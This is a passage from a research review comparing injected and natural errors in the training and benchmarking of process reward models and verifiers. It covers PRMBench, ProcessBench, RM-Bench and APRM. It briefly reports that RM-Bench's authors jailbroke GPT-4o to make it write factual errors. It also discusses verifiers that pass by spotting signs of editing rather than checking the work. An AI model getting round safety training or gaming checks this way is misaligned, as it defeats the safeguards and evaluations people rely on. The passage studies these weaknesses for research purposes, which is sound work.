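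The same arithmetic makes ProcessBench a hard test for PRMs. A PRM that judges 90% of steps correctly will get through a correct nine-step solution without a false alarm only 39% of the time. A PRM can therefore judge single steps well and still have a low F1 score on long solutions.

### Wrong moves in planning problems

Pisano and Navigli get exact step labels without editing any solutions. They use planning problems, in which an agent has to reach a goal through a series of allowed actions. In one example, the agent moves cars across a river on a ferry that holds one car. A planner, a program that finds the shortest sequence of actions to the goal, can evaluate every possible action.

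At each point, their program draws several actions at random, including impossible ones, and gives each a reward.

| Action | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | Loading a second car onto a full ferry |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 | Pushing a box into a corner that it can't leave |
| Has to be undone | 0.5 | Crossing without the car that is waiting |
| Allowed but not the best | 0.75 | Taking an unnecessary detour |
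| Best | 1 | Loading the car that has to cross |

The program turns each action into a sentence and adds it to the data. It then carries out the best action and repeats the process from the new state. As a result, every step in the data follows only correct steps. The full dataset has almost a million steps from about 14,700 problems of 11 kinds.

These wrong steps are neither injected nor natural errors in the usual sense, since no one altered a correct step and no language model made the mistakes while trying to solve the problem. Random actions resemble the output of a random injector, and many are probably much easier to reject than a competent model's mistakes.

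A PRM that Pisano and Navigli trained only on planning data had an F1 score of 91.3 on new planning problems of the kinds it had trained on and 84.0 on a kind they had held out. But it scored only 18.4 on ProcessBench, almost the same as Chi and Wang's Llama model after training on injected logic errors. Pisano and Navigli note that their sentences come from templates and are less fluent than a model's own reasoning, so they recommend mixing the planning data with other data.

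They did this with two language models and several sets of training data. Each cell in the next table gives the F1 score on ProcessBench without and then with the planning data. GSM8K is the easiest part of the benchmark and Omni-MATH the hardest.

| Model and other training data | All of ProcessBench | GSM8K | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Math-Shepherd | 30.4 → 44.0 | 67.4 → 71.7 | 7.6 → 23.2 |
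| Llama, PRM800K | 46.9 → 49.3 | 61.1 → 71.4 | 38.6 → 36.8 |
| Qwen, PRM800K | 60.6 → 62.9 | 70.4 → 77.3 | 53.2 → 51.6 |
| Qwen's own PRM, large private dataset | 73.5 → 73.6 | 82.4 → 83.2 | 66.3 → 66.5 |

The reported 13.4% gain is an average of relative improvements, and most of it comes from the first row. When the other data had human labels, the planning data added just over two points. All of that gain came from easier problems, and scores on the hardest ones fell slightly.

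The large gain in the first row probably came from the PRM flagging more steps as errors. Labels from repeated sampling had made it far too lenient. On Omni-MATH, it found only 4.0% of the errors while passing 96.7% of the correct solutions. Adding planning data raised the share of errors found to 13.6% and lowered the share of correct solutions passed to 79.7%. Flagging more steps can raise a PRM's F1 score this way even if it has become no better at telling good steps from bad, so a stricter threshold might have achieved some of the same improvement without the planning data.

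The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of planning data from that of more data. The mixtures were half planning data and half other data, so they were twice as large as the datasets they were compared with, and there was no control with the same amount of additional mathematical data. In one case, a change in the loss function mattered more than the extra data. PRM800K labels steps as good, neutral or bad, and an earlier PRM trained on it had merged the neutral steps with the good ones. Pisano and Navigli kept all three labels as graded scores and reached 60.6, compared with 56.5 for the earlier PRM with the same base model.

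The evidence for planning data is better outside mathematics. MR-Ben tests whether models can find the first wrong step in subjects such as physics and medicine. Its average F1 score outside mathematics rose from 25.9 to 35.7 for Llama and from 27.6 to 33.5 for Qwen, both trained on PRM800K. Scores also rose on PRMBench, another test of PRMs.

Pisano and Navigli also read 100 judgements and found that the planning data helped PRMs detect when a solution had set up the problem wrongly. In one combinatorics problem, the solution assumed that certain objects had to stay grouped, which ruled out valid arrangements. Only the PRM with planning data lowered its score sharply. Planning problems teach a model to check whether an action's conditions hold, and that may transfer to checking whether an assumption is allowed. That would be useful because edits to single numbers don't produce such errors.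 But the finding about setup errors comes from reading examples, not from a count.

### Natural errors with machine-checked labels

In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use mistakes that language models make themselves. Their method, FoVer, gives Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B problems written in formal symbols and uses a program to check each step of their solutions. They argue that injecting errors into finished solutions produces artificial and unnatural mistakes, but they don't compare the two approaches experimentally.

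For logic problems, Kamoi and colleagues use Z3, a program that decides whether a set of statements can all be true at once. Z3 checks whether a step's premises can all be true while its conclusion is false. If they can't, the conclusion follows. For example, inferring C from "B" and "A implies B" is wrong because both premises can be true while C is false. For arithmetic word problems, they have a model translate each problem into the language of Isabelle, a proof checker, which checks one step at a time while assuming that the others are correct. FoVer thus uses the alternative convention, in which a valid step after a mistake still counts as correct.

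The errors occur naturally, but they are the kind that occur in a formal language. In one example, a model concludes that B is false from a fact about a different symbol, BA. The check can also miss mistakes in understanding the question. In one word problem about someone's age, the translation into Isabelle added 2005 to the age. The check takes the translated problem as given, so it labeled the step that repeated this mistake "correct". Such data doesn't train a PRM to compare a solution with the original question.

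Kamoi and colleagues tested their PRMs on ProcessBench's human labels but reported step-level AUC instead of F1. For Llama, AUC rose from 67.4% without PRM training to 77.3% with it, and for Qwen it rose from 75.9% to 85.8%. These figures can't be compared with the F1 scores above, because AUC needs no threshold and doesn't require the PRM to judge a whole solution correctly.

The gains were much smaller when the PRMs had to choose among seven solutions. Average accuracy on four sets of math problems rose from 53.0% to 54.7% for Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% for Qwen. On MATH, the Llama PRM did slightly worse than the untrained model. Kamoi and colleagues used at most 250 questions from each set.

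A PRM trained on 10,000 steps chose about as well as one trained on all 40,000, so the amount of data seems to matter little here. Comparing a trained PRM with an untrained model doesn't show what formal checking adds, because any reasonable step labels might have helped. Existing PRMs trained on human or sampled labels provide another comparison, on tasks outside mathematics and logic. FoVer's Llama PRM was the best of its group on most of these tasks, while its Qwen PRM did about as well as the untrained model.

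The results for FoVer and for Chi and Wang's injected errors can't be compared fairly, even though both studies use logic, the same two model families and several of the same tests. Their test conditions must differ a great deal, because the untrained Llama model scores 26.4% in one study and 72.9% in the other on ANLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A fair comparison would be useful, but it would need both kinds of training data in the same experiment.

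Exact labels can also make a PRM too strict. In one solution, a model harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step. The untrained model scored the step 1.00, but the FoVer PRM scored it 0.68. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that PRMs trained on formal labels learn to penalize small imprecisions that a mathematician would accept.

### Step errors written by a language model

Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, tested one set of PRMs on both injected and natural errors in mathematics. To inject errors, they started with solutions that people had labelled step by step. A language model decided whether a step could contain a certain type of error, since, for example, only a step with a calculation can contain a miscalculation. Llama-3-70B then received the problem and the correct steps so far, and wrote a next step containing that type of error.

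Li and colleagues trained a separate PRM for each of six error types: contradicting the question, contradicting an earlier step, ignoring an instruction, miscalculating, stating a false fact and inventing an unverifiable one. Their injector stayed fixed, whereas Juneja and colleagues train theirs to produce errors that the PRM misses.

The natural errors came from GPT-3.5's solutions to MATH problems. People marked the errors by type, with 50 solutions for each type. The PRMs' average F1 score, this time the usual combination of precision and recall, was 0.499 on the injected errors and 0.484 on the natural ones, so performance hardly dropped.

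That is much better than Wu and colleagues' self-correcting models did, but the test was easier in one important way, since it included only natural errors of the injector's own six types, in equal numbers. Each solution also contained at least one error of the type in question, so the test doesn't measure how often the PRMs would flag errors in a flawless solution. The scores were also low on both sets, and GPT-3.5 reached 0.513 on the injected errors with only a prompt.

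Li and colleagues also used their PRMs to choose among 64 solutions by Llama-3-70B. Here they included a control that the other studies lack, an ordinary PRM trained on the same injected errors without the information about error types. The next table shows the accuracy of the chosen solutions when all the PRMs were built on Longformer, a small language model. The test had 100 problems from each set, so a difference of 0.01 is one problem.

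| Way of choosing | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, no PRM | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| PRM trained on the original human-labelled solutions | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's sampled labels | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| One PRM trained on injected errors, types removed | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Six PRMs trained on injected errors, one per type | 0.94 | 0.57 |

Li and colleagues expanded 700 human-labelled solutions from each set into 12,000 examples with injected errors. A single PRM trained on this larger dataset did no better on GSM8K than one trained on the original solutions, and only one problem better on MATH. The injected errors helped only when a separate PRM was trained for each error type.

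Information about error types was not enough by itself. A single PRM that classified errors by type scored 0.90 and 0.54, and it tended to predict "no error" because most steps had none. Each of the six PRMs checked for only one type of error, which may have made the task easier. But combining six models can also improve a choice by averaging out their individual mistakes, so a fair test of the injected errors would compare these PRMs with six trained on natural errors.

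## Are injected errors a fair test of a verifier?

Many benchmarks for comparing verifiers contain injected errors. As the pens example showed, a verifier that has learned to recognise signs of editing can score well on these benchmarks and still miss natural errors.

### Natural and induced errors on the same questions

*RewardBench 2* includes a test of factual accuracy built from answers to real users' questions. Some are ordinary answers from nine language models, and others were generated with a system prompt that told the model to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o then sorted all the answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Each test item combines one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones, so a reward model that guesses is right 25% of the time. As a check, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also picked the most accurate of the four, and its developers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which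 Claude disagreed with GPT-4o.

They tried taking the wrong answers only from ordinary sampling, only from the prompted answers, and from both. The version with natural errors was the hardest, and they concluded that reward models are "adept at picking up on induced errors". But natural errors alone gave them too few items, so the published test mixes 213 natural and 269 induced cases. (These add up to 482, although the benchmark lists 475 items.)

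The comparison doesn't show why induced errors are easier. A model that is trying to make mistakes may make more blatant ones, or its answers may have some other trait that makes them easy to detect. Unreliable labels could also make the natural version look harder, because a good reward model will be marked wrong on any item that both judges mislabeled. On the other hand, the filter removes items the judges disagree on, and these probably include the subtlest natural errors.

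The developers also compared items whose four answers came from one model with items that mixed models. Scores on the differently built versions had correlations above 0.85, so how the items are built probably matters little when ranking existing reward models. But a correlation of 0.85 leaves about 28% of the variance unexplained. The comparison also can't show how a reward model trained on prompted errors would do, unless such models were included.

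The benchmark's other parts fit the same pattern, but only loosely. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best-scoring reward model, got 98.4% on a part where the wrong answers are replies to a slightly altered question. It got 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on following precise instructions, where the wrong answers are natural. But these are different tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on mathematics (89.8%) than on the altered questions (80.5%).

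### Do the same PRMs lead on PRMBench and ProcessBench?

PRMs have one major benchmark with natural errors and one with injected errors. The solutions in ProcessBench are natural attempts by language models. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to include a requested type of error. It has 6,216 problems with 83,456 labelled steps.

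PRMBench has nine categories. Four cover unsound steps, namely false statements, contradictions between steps, rules used outside the domain where they hold, and false claims made with great confidence. Another four cover missing conditions, subtly altered statements that still look right, redundant steps, and circular reasoning. The last category contains only correct solutions, written by another model, and tests whether a PRM accepts several routes to the same answer. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the data. They judged over 92% of the modifications correct and reasonable, and found that over 98% of the modified solutions differed from the original.

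PRMBench's main measure combines an F1 score for wrong steps with one for correct steps. Random guessing scores 50, people score 83.8, and the best model in the original study scored 68.8.

Comparing the two benchmarks doesn't isolate the effect of injection, because they differ in other ways. ProcessBench requires the exact position of the first error, while PRMBench scores all steps. PRMBench also counts redundant steps as faults, although Song and colleagues note that they don't make a solution incorrect. Errors tend to come later in PRMBench, where solutions average 13.4 steps and the first error comes at step 7.8 on average. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that a large share of the errors came within the first few steps. Song and colleagues found that some PRMs, including Math-Shepherd, detect later errors more reliably than earlier ones, so PRMBench may overstate how well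 these models detect errors.

*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on both benchmarks. Its PRM, PathFinder, first checks a step for mathematical errors and inconsistencies, then uses the results to score the step.

| PRM | PRMBench (injected errors) | ProcessBench (natural errors) |
|---|---|---|
| PathFinder-PRM-7B | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.5 |
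| PathFinder, PRM800K data only | 65.0 | 65.2 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 58.3 | 58.5 |
| RLHFlow-Mistral-8B | 54.4 | 28.4 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 54.2 | 26.6 |
| Math-PSA-7B | 52.3 | 40.3 |
| Llemma-PRM800K-7B | 52.0 | 38.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 31.5 |

The same three PRMs lead on PRMBench, which uses injected errors, and ProcessBench, which uses natural ones, but the top two trade places. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the benchmarks is 0.79. The order changes more among the lower-ranked models. RLHFlow-Mistral is 7.4 points ahead of Math-Shepherd on PRMBench but 3.1 points behind it on ProcessBench. ReasonEval-7B narrowly beats the Qwen model trained on PRM800K on PRMBench but trails it by 17.5 points on ProcessBench.

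Such rankings can depend heavily on which reported score is used. An eleventh model, Skywork-PRM-7B, scores 65.1 in PRMBench's main table but 36.2 in another table of the same paper and in the comparison by Pala and colleagues. It would rank third with the higher score and last with the lower one.

Song and colleagues took solutions from both the training and test sets of PRM800K, so a PRM trained on PRM800K may have seen the correct originals and could detect the edits from memory. The table shows little sign of this, since Llemma-PRM800K ranks ninth of ten on PRMBench and seventh on ProcessBench.

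The table also can't show whether training on injected errors inflates PRMBench scores, since these PRMs were trained mainly on model-written solutions labeled by people or automatic methods. To find out, someone would have to train one PRM on injected errors and another on natural ones, with the same base model and amount of data, and test them on both benchmarks. If the injection-trained PRM scored higher on PRMBench but lower on ProcessBench, that would be good evidence of inflation.

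Song and colleagues also compared PRMBench with best-of-8 selection. Across seven PRMs, the rank correlation between the two was −0.05, and Math-Shepherd, the worst on PRMBench, chose correct answers slightly more often than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (74.3% against 73.4%). They take this as evidence that picking good final answers and finding wrong steps are different skills. But all seven PRMs scored between 72.7% and 75.1% on best-of-8, so we can't conclude much from their order.

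### RM-Bench: when the wrong answer is better presented

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model still prefers the correct answer when the wrong one has a more appealing style. Its three difficulty levels depend on the style of the answers, not on the errors in them. Each answer has a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. In easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in normal ones the styles match, and in hard ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

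One example asks about Schrödinger's cat. One model gave a reward of 4.48 to a correct answer that mentions quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model overall, averaged 70.1% accuracy. On hard comparisons, leading models reached only 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

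Only the chat part contains injected errors. GPT-4o wrote the correct answers, and Liu and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, to make it insert factual mistakes. People then checked both answers. The errors in mathematics and code are natural, because Liu and colleagues sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one right and one wrong.

In the chat part, the wrong answers are about 16% longer than the correct ones in both detailed styles (406 tokens against 351, and 489 against 423), while in mathematics the lengths differ by less than 1%. The chat test is therefore slightly harder for reward models that favour long answers, but it would be easier for a verifier that had learned to penalise extra length.

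A model's scores on the two kinds of error can differ widely. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that lists the differences between two answers before judging which of them matter. On RM-Bench, this 8-billion-parameter model scores 73.1% on chat and 75.9% on mathematics, while JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B scores 54.2% and 86.4%, and ArmoRM scores 67.8% and 57.5%. Much of the gap between chat and mathematics probably reflects the difference between knowing facts and checking calculations, so RM-Bench can't separate the effect of injection from the effect of subject.

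### An error hidden in a long answer

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, tested whether the position of an injected error matters. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted an error into each answer, either a false statement that GPT-4o wrote to fit the surrounding text or a harmful phrase from a prepared list. They put a similar but true or harmless passage at the same place in the chosen answer, so both answers had an insertion.

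There is one insertion point for every 1,000 tokens. If each pair tests one point, this matches the total of 7,200 pairs, since 100 requests × 36 points (1 + 2 + … + 8) × 2 kinds of error = 7,200.

GPT-4o became less accurate as answers got longer, and it did worse on errors in the middle than near the beginning or end. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a reward model that gives a single score, handled long answers well but detected errors best when they were near the end. A benchmark that puts its errors there would therefore favour this model over GPT-4o, even if the errors were perfectly realistic.

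Huang and colleagues left out reasoning problems because an inserted error would disrupt the logical flow. This is the break between steps described earlier, which can reveal that an error was inserted, and a matching harmless insertion would not remove it.

### Four comparisons that separate checking from spotting edits

The matched insertion is one of several possible controls, and extending the earlier worked case shows how they differ in strength. Suppose again that editing leaves a signature in 95% of edited texts, whether or not the edit introduces an error, and that unedited texts never have one. Checking the work settles 70% of pairs, and ties count as half right. The last column describes a verifier that rejects the answer with the signature and checks the work only when the signature doesn't distinguish the answers.

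| Pair (correct answer against wrong answer) | Reads the signature | Checks the answer | Signature first, then checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original against injected error | 97.5% | 85% | 99% |
| Harmlessly edited original against injected error | 50% | 85% | 82% |
| Repaired natural error against the unrepaired one | 2.5% | 85% | 4% |
| Natural correct answer against natural wrong answer | 50% | 85% | 85% |

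The harmless edit exposes a verifier that relies entirely on the signature, but it makes only a three-point difference to the mixed one, which is easy to miss in a small test. The third row is a much more revealing test, in which a person or a program corrects the mistake in a natural wrong answer, so the edited text is the correct one. Both verifiers that use the signature choose the wrong answer almost every time.

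The mixed verifier does as well as the honest checker on natural pairs. Its reliance on the signature of editing does no harm when it judges unedited answers, but it could matter in a system that revises its drafts, because the signature might appear only in the corrected draft.

Researchers seldom use the repair control. Ivanov and colleagues came close in *ToolHACE*, where they kept a wrong answer word for word and changed the tool's output so that the answer became correct. Software histories also contain suitable pairs, since a bug fix is an edit that turns faulty code into working code.

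Even with harmless edits in the data, a verifier can still learn to reject improbable wording, since injected errors tend to be improbable. To limit this, the harmless passage should be about as surprising as the false one, for example a true but little-known fact.

### A person fooled is not a model fooled

Another control is a classifier that predicts whether a text has been edited. If it does well, the reason is ambiguous, as with OpenAI's tampering classifiers, because it may be detecting the error itself rather than other signs of editing. Training it to separate harmlessly edited texts from unedited ones would remove the ambiguity, since neither kind contains an injected error.

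In *Wronging a Right*, Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel (2018) trained a translation model to turn correct English into sentences with the mistakes that language learners make. For each of three ways of sampling from the model, they mixed 50 of its sentences with 50 by real learners and had one person pick out those that were clearly artificial.

| Sampling method | Artificial sentences found, of 50 | Real sentences wrongly picked, of 50 | F1 |
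|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely word | 13 | 3 | 39.4 |
| Random, at low temperature | 14 | 8 | 38.9 |
| Beam search | 7 | 7 | 22.2 |

In the samples that Kasewa and colleagues labelled, the mix of artificial errors was clearly different from the mix of real ones, although they conclude that most of their artificial sentences can't be told from real ones. By part of speech, nouns accounted for 13% of the learners' errors and 35% to 43% of the artificial ones. Spelling mistakes made up 11% of the real errors and 1% to 4% of the artificial ones. About a third of the artificial errors required removing a word, compared with 14% of the real ones.

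On an equal mixture of real and artificial errors, a crude rule that calls every noun error artificial and every other error real would be right 61% to 65% of the time. The person in the test classified 50% to 60% of the sentences correctly. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the rule judges single errors whose part of speech is already known. Kasewa and colleagues also say that they may have labelled errors differently from the people who labelled the learners' text. But a person reading one sentence at a time can't notice that noun errors are too common, while a verifier can combine hundreds of weak regularities like this one over thousands of examples.

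Even so, adding the artificial errors to the human-labelled training data raised a detector's score on real learners' essays from 48.2 to 55.6, on a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. So an injector can leave statistical traces and still produce good training data, as long as the final test uses real errors.

### Natural tests and their labels

A natural test set avoids signatures. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) shows how much difference this can make. It tests a confidence score for text-to-SQL systems, which turn a question into a database query and answer from the result. The score combines several checks and is used to withhold doubtful answers.

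The researchers planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each, in answers labelled correct. When an error changed the query, they ran the new query and had the model rewrite its answer to match, so that the two didn't contradict each other. The four checks that are fixed rules caught every planted error of their kind. The checks that use a language model as a judge led to 70% to 90% of theirs being withheld. But the score withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the system had actually produced.

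One reason is that the planted errors came from the same checklist as the checks. As a control, the researchers also rescored the same correct answers without any edit, and the score withheld between a third and two fifths of them. Some of the planted errors it appeared to catch were therefore in answers it would have withheld anyway. If these controls are typical of correct answers, the score withholds natural errors only slightly more often than correct answers.

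Natural test sets have a problem too, because someone has to label them. Zheng and colleagues' doctoral-level annotators struggled with the hardest problems even though they had reference solutions. The first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions included in ProcessBench.

Automatic labels for natural errors can be so inaccurate that a test on those errors is less fair than one on injected errors. *AtomCite* (2026) studies verifiers that check whether a cited page of a document supports a claim. When people audited a sample of the labels, they disagreed with 7.2% of those for injected errors, but with 65.3% and 36.7% of those for two groups of natural errors. With the uncorrected labels, a simple method that read only the extracted text appeared better than one that looked at the page images. The audit reversed the order. The text-only method had wrongly flagged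 nearly half of the supported claims, and many of these false alarms matched incorrect labels.

### Realistic proportions

Tests built from injected errors usually contain equal numbers of each type of error, because their makers choose the types. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tests reviewing systems on 100 errors planted in ten papers and sampled evenly across categories. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all the systems had trouble noticing omissions. The study acknowledges that its errors may not resemble those in real papers and suggests weighting the results by how common each type is.

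If a verifier catches a share $R_t$ of injected errors of type $t$, and that type makes up a share $w_t$ of natural errors, the adjusted detection rate is

$$R = \sum_t w_t R_t.$$

A verifier that catches 90% of miscalculations and 30% of misread questions would catch 60% of errors in a test set split evenly between the two. If four in five natural errors are misreadings, reweighting the result to match gives 42%. Reweighting corrects for the mix of error types, but not for where errors of a given type are placed.

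The share of correct answers matters too, as the base-rate calculation for bug detectors showed. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* doesn't count false alarms. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) does, but its method penalises thorough reviewers. Its researchers planted exactly five errors in each document and counted every other reported problem as a false alarm, even if it was a genuine defect. If a document had three genuine defects as well as the five planted errors, a perfect reviewer would report eight problems and get a precision of 62.5%, while a reviewer that recognised only planted errors would get 100%.

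### OptArgus: clean, injected and natural cases side by side

*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors on all three kinds of case. The task was optimisation modelling, in which a language model turns a description of a planning problem into mathematical formulas and program code. Typical mistakes are writing "at most two" where the description requires exactly two, or allowing fractions where only whole numbers make sense. Formulas or code with such a mistake can still produce the right final answer by luck.

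Li and colleagues collected 484 correct optimisation models checked by experts, made 1,266 faulty versions, each with one injected error, and had 13 language models attempt the same 484 problems. Experts labelled all 6,292 attempts. The two detectors are a single prompt that inspects everything at once and OptArgus, which sends each case to specialised prompts for objectives, variables, constraints and code, then merges their findings.

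| Test | Measure | Single prompt | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (484) | Cases with no false alarm | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Clean (484) | Findings per case | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Injected (1,266) | First finding in the right one of four categories | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Injected (1,266) | First finding names the exact type of error | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| Injected (1,266) | Findings per case | 2.15 | 1.22 |
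| Natural (6,292) | F1 for detecting a faulty model | 0.521 | 0.617 |
| Natural (6,292) | F1 for the category of error, all labels pooled | 0.379 | 0.486 |

OptArgus wins on every measure, so the injected and natural cases give the same winner. The two tests use different measures, though, so the table doesn't show how much harder natural errors are. The injected test measures whether the first finding is right on models that all contain an error, while the natural test also counts false alarms on sound models.

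The clean cases explain much of what the injected ones can't show. The single prompt raised a false alarm on more than half of the correct models, yet it trailed by only 4.4 points at naming the category of an injected error. A benchmark made only of faulty cases would have made the two detectors look nearly equal. (OptArgus also reported fewer findings per injected case, which hints at the same difference.)

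The mix of errors also differs. In the natural set, 46% of the category labels are for mistakes about variables and only 4% are for mistakes about the objective. The classification that guided the injections has 18 types of error for each, so the injected set probably contains far too many errors about the objective. Both detectors rely on prompts and weren't trained on the injected cases, so the comparison doesn't test whether training on such errors would favour one of them.

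The next table lists which studies used which controls, including some from earlier sections.

| Control | Studies that used it |
|---|---|
| Harmless edit in the correct answer | Huang and colleagues; Kryściński and colleagues, in their training data |
| Error removed from a wrong answer | No full example here; Ivanov and colleagues changed the context instead |
| Prediction of editing | McAleese and colleagues, with classifiers; Kasewa and colleagues, with a person |
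| Match between injected errors and a model's own | Wu and colleagues |
| Unedited correct cases | Li and colleagues; *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* |
| Natural errors in the test | *RewardBench 2*; Liu and colleagues, for mathematics and code; *AtomCite*; Li and colleagues; Kasewa and colleagues; McAleese and colleagues |
| Realistic share of correct cases | He and colleagues; Lin and colleagues; Li and colleagues, in their natural set |

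### Testing on the answers a verifier will actually judge

Even a test that uses natural errors can mislead if those errors come from models other than the one the verifier will judge. RewardBench 2 compared reward models' benchmark scores with their performance in best-of-16 selection and reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, the average score had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy in best-of-16 selection. In reinforcement learning, a higher score did not always lead to a better result. Training started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A reward model built on the same Tulu model scored only 49.8 on the benchmark but raised the average to 60.2, while one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.9 and raised the average only to 54.5.

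The developers attribute the failure to the two models' different origins. A reward model may misjudge unfamiliar answers more badly than familiar ones, even though models with shared origins also share blind spots.

*Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that these errors shift as the policy improves, so a verifier's accuracy before policy training is a poor guide to its accuracy during training. The review recommends measuring a verifier on the policy's own outputs and probing it with adversarial examples. For a verifier trained on injected errors, this means collecting and labelling fresh answers from the policy at several points during training, because even a carefully built natural test set goes out of date as the policy learns.

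## How can negatives be brought closer to natural errors?

Injected training errors, like test sets, go out of date when the policy changes but the injector stays fixed. Some researchers train the injector, sample a model's own mistakes, or build wrong answers without editing anything. Others keep the edits but arrange the pairs so that traces of editing no longer reveal the label.

### Training the injector against the verifier

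Juneja and colleagues replace the fixed injector with a model that learns from the verifier's mistakes. In their method, APRM (adversarially trained process reward models), a generator rewrites one correct step of a solution and a PRM judges the new step. Both start as Llama-3.1-8B. The reward for each depends on the PRM's verdict and on whether the step is wrong.

| Rewritten step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
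|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The generator gains a point only when it writes a wrong step that the PRM accepts. As the PRM improves, only errors that are harder to detect still earn that point.

The correct steps come from the reference solutions in MATH. An automatic check decides whether the generator's version of a step is wrong, so no person or large model has to judge it. The check first requires the new step to be between half and twice as long as the original, similar in meaning, and within a Levenshtein distance of 0.35, a much looser limit than the 0.05 in RISE. It then tests the content, for example by comparing formulas symbolically, evaluating them numerically and looking for mismatched units. Juneja and colleagues alternate between training the two models,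 updating one five times while the other stays fixed. Half of the PRM's examples are original steps, and the other half come from the current generator and its earlier versions, so that the PRM keeps catching older errors.

The check treats the reference step as the standard, so it may mark a valid step wrong if that step takes another route and uses different formulas and numbers. The generator would then earn a point for a correct step, and the PRM would lose one for accepting it.

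Two models that train against each other can also go round in circles. To dampen this, each update counts the current gradient twice and subtracts the previous one:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\big(2F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})\big),$$

where $z$ holds the weights of both models, $F$ their gradients and $\eta$ the learning rate. Without this rule, the accuracy of one solver model on three tests fell from 85.2% to 79.2%. Juneja and colleagues also prove that the game has an equilibrium, a point where neither model can do better by changing alone. The proof concerns probability distributions over outputs, and they don't claim that training reaches the equilibrium.

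In the main test, the trained PRM guides a separate solver model, which can try each step up to five times. Juneja and colleagues report that APRM beats ReST-MCTS, the strongest of the other PRMs, which gets its step labels from a tree search. The average gain is 3.4 points across five mathematics tests and four solvers, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, which contains engineering entrance exam problems unlike the training data. The individual scores they list give smaller gains, with a plain average of 2.3 points.

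| Test | APRM's average lead over ReST-MCTS |
|---|---|
| MATH (source of the training problems) | −0.9 |
| AMC | +1.6 |
| AIME | +2.6 |
| JEEBench | +3.1 |
| OlympiadBench | +5.2 |

Part of the discrepancy may come from one solver, Gemma-3-27B. With that solver, the listed average for ReST-MCTS is 12.6 points below APRM's, although ReST-MCTS trails by at most 6.4 points on any single test. The claim that PRMs trained on fixed data become less useful as solvers grow stronger is based on the same average, so it is doubtful. APRM's gains on unfamiliar problems still look real, since it leads on OlympiadBench and JEEBench with all four solvers.

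APRM also did well as a reward for reinforcement learning. Gemma-3-12B reached 58.6% on JEEBench when trained with APRM's scores, compared with 51.6% with ReST-MCTS and 48.2% when rewarded only for correct final answers.

### Does the generator learn natural errors or just hard ones?

The generator's errors change during training, as in one problem about a die with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, whose numbers change after the first roll. After 500 training steps, the generator writes that there are three odd numbers but lists only two. After 1,000, it misreads the rule for changing the numbers. After 3,000, it correctly finds that the chance of rolling a 2 is 2/6 in one case and 1/6 in the other, but averages the two equally to get 1/4. The second case is twice as likely as the first, so the right answer is 2/9.

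A student or a language model might well make the last mistake. But the text is nearly twice as long as the original step and shares little of its wording, so it seems to exceed the distance limit of 0.35. The errors that stay within it are probably less varied than this example suggests.

The rewards favour errors that the PRM accepts, and nothing in them favours errors that solvers make. Training does include a penalty for moving away from the original model and a bonus for variety, each with a weight of 0.01. If $\pi_0(a)$ is the original model's probability of writing the step $a$, and $V(a)$ is the average reward for it, the best generator under these two terms satisfies

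$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a)^{1/2}\, e^{V(a)/0.02}.$$

If the PRM accepts one wrong step 50% of the time and another 60% of the time, their rewards differ by 0.1. At the optimum, this multiplies the odds of the second step relative to the first by $e^5$, or about 150, so the two would be equally common even if the original model was 150 times less likely to write the second. Training is short and probably stops far from this optimum, but the penalty is too weak to keep the errors natural. The bug inserter that Choi and colleagues trained drifted in a similar way.

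The PRM's remaining blind spots also seem to follow the generator's limits. Juneja and colleagues found that APRM often accepts a theorem applied where its conditions don't hold. In one case, a solver used the alternating series test on

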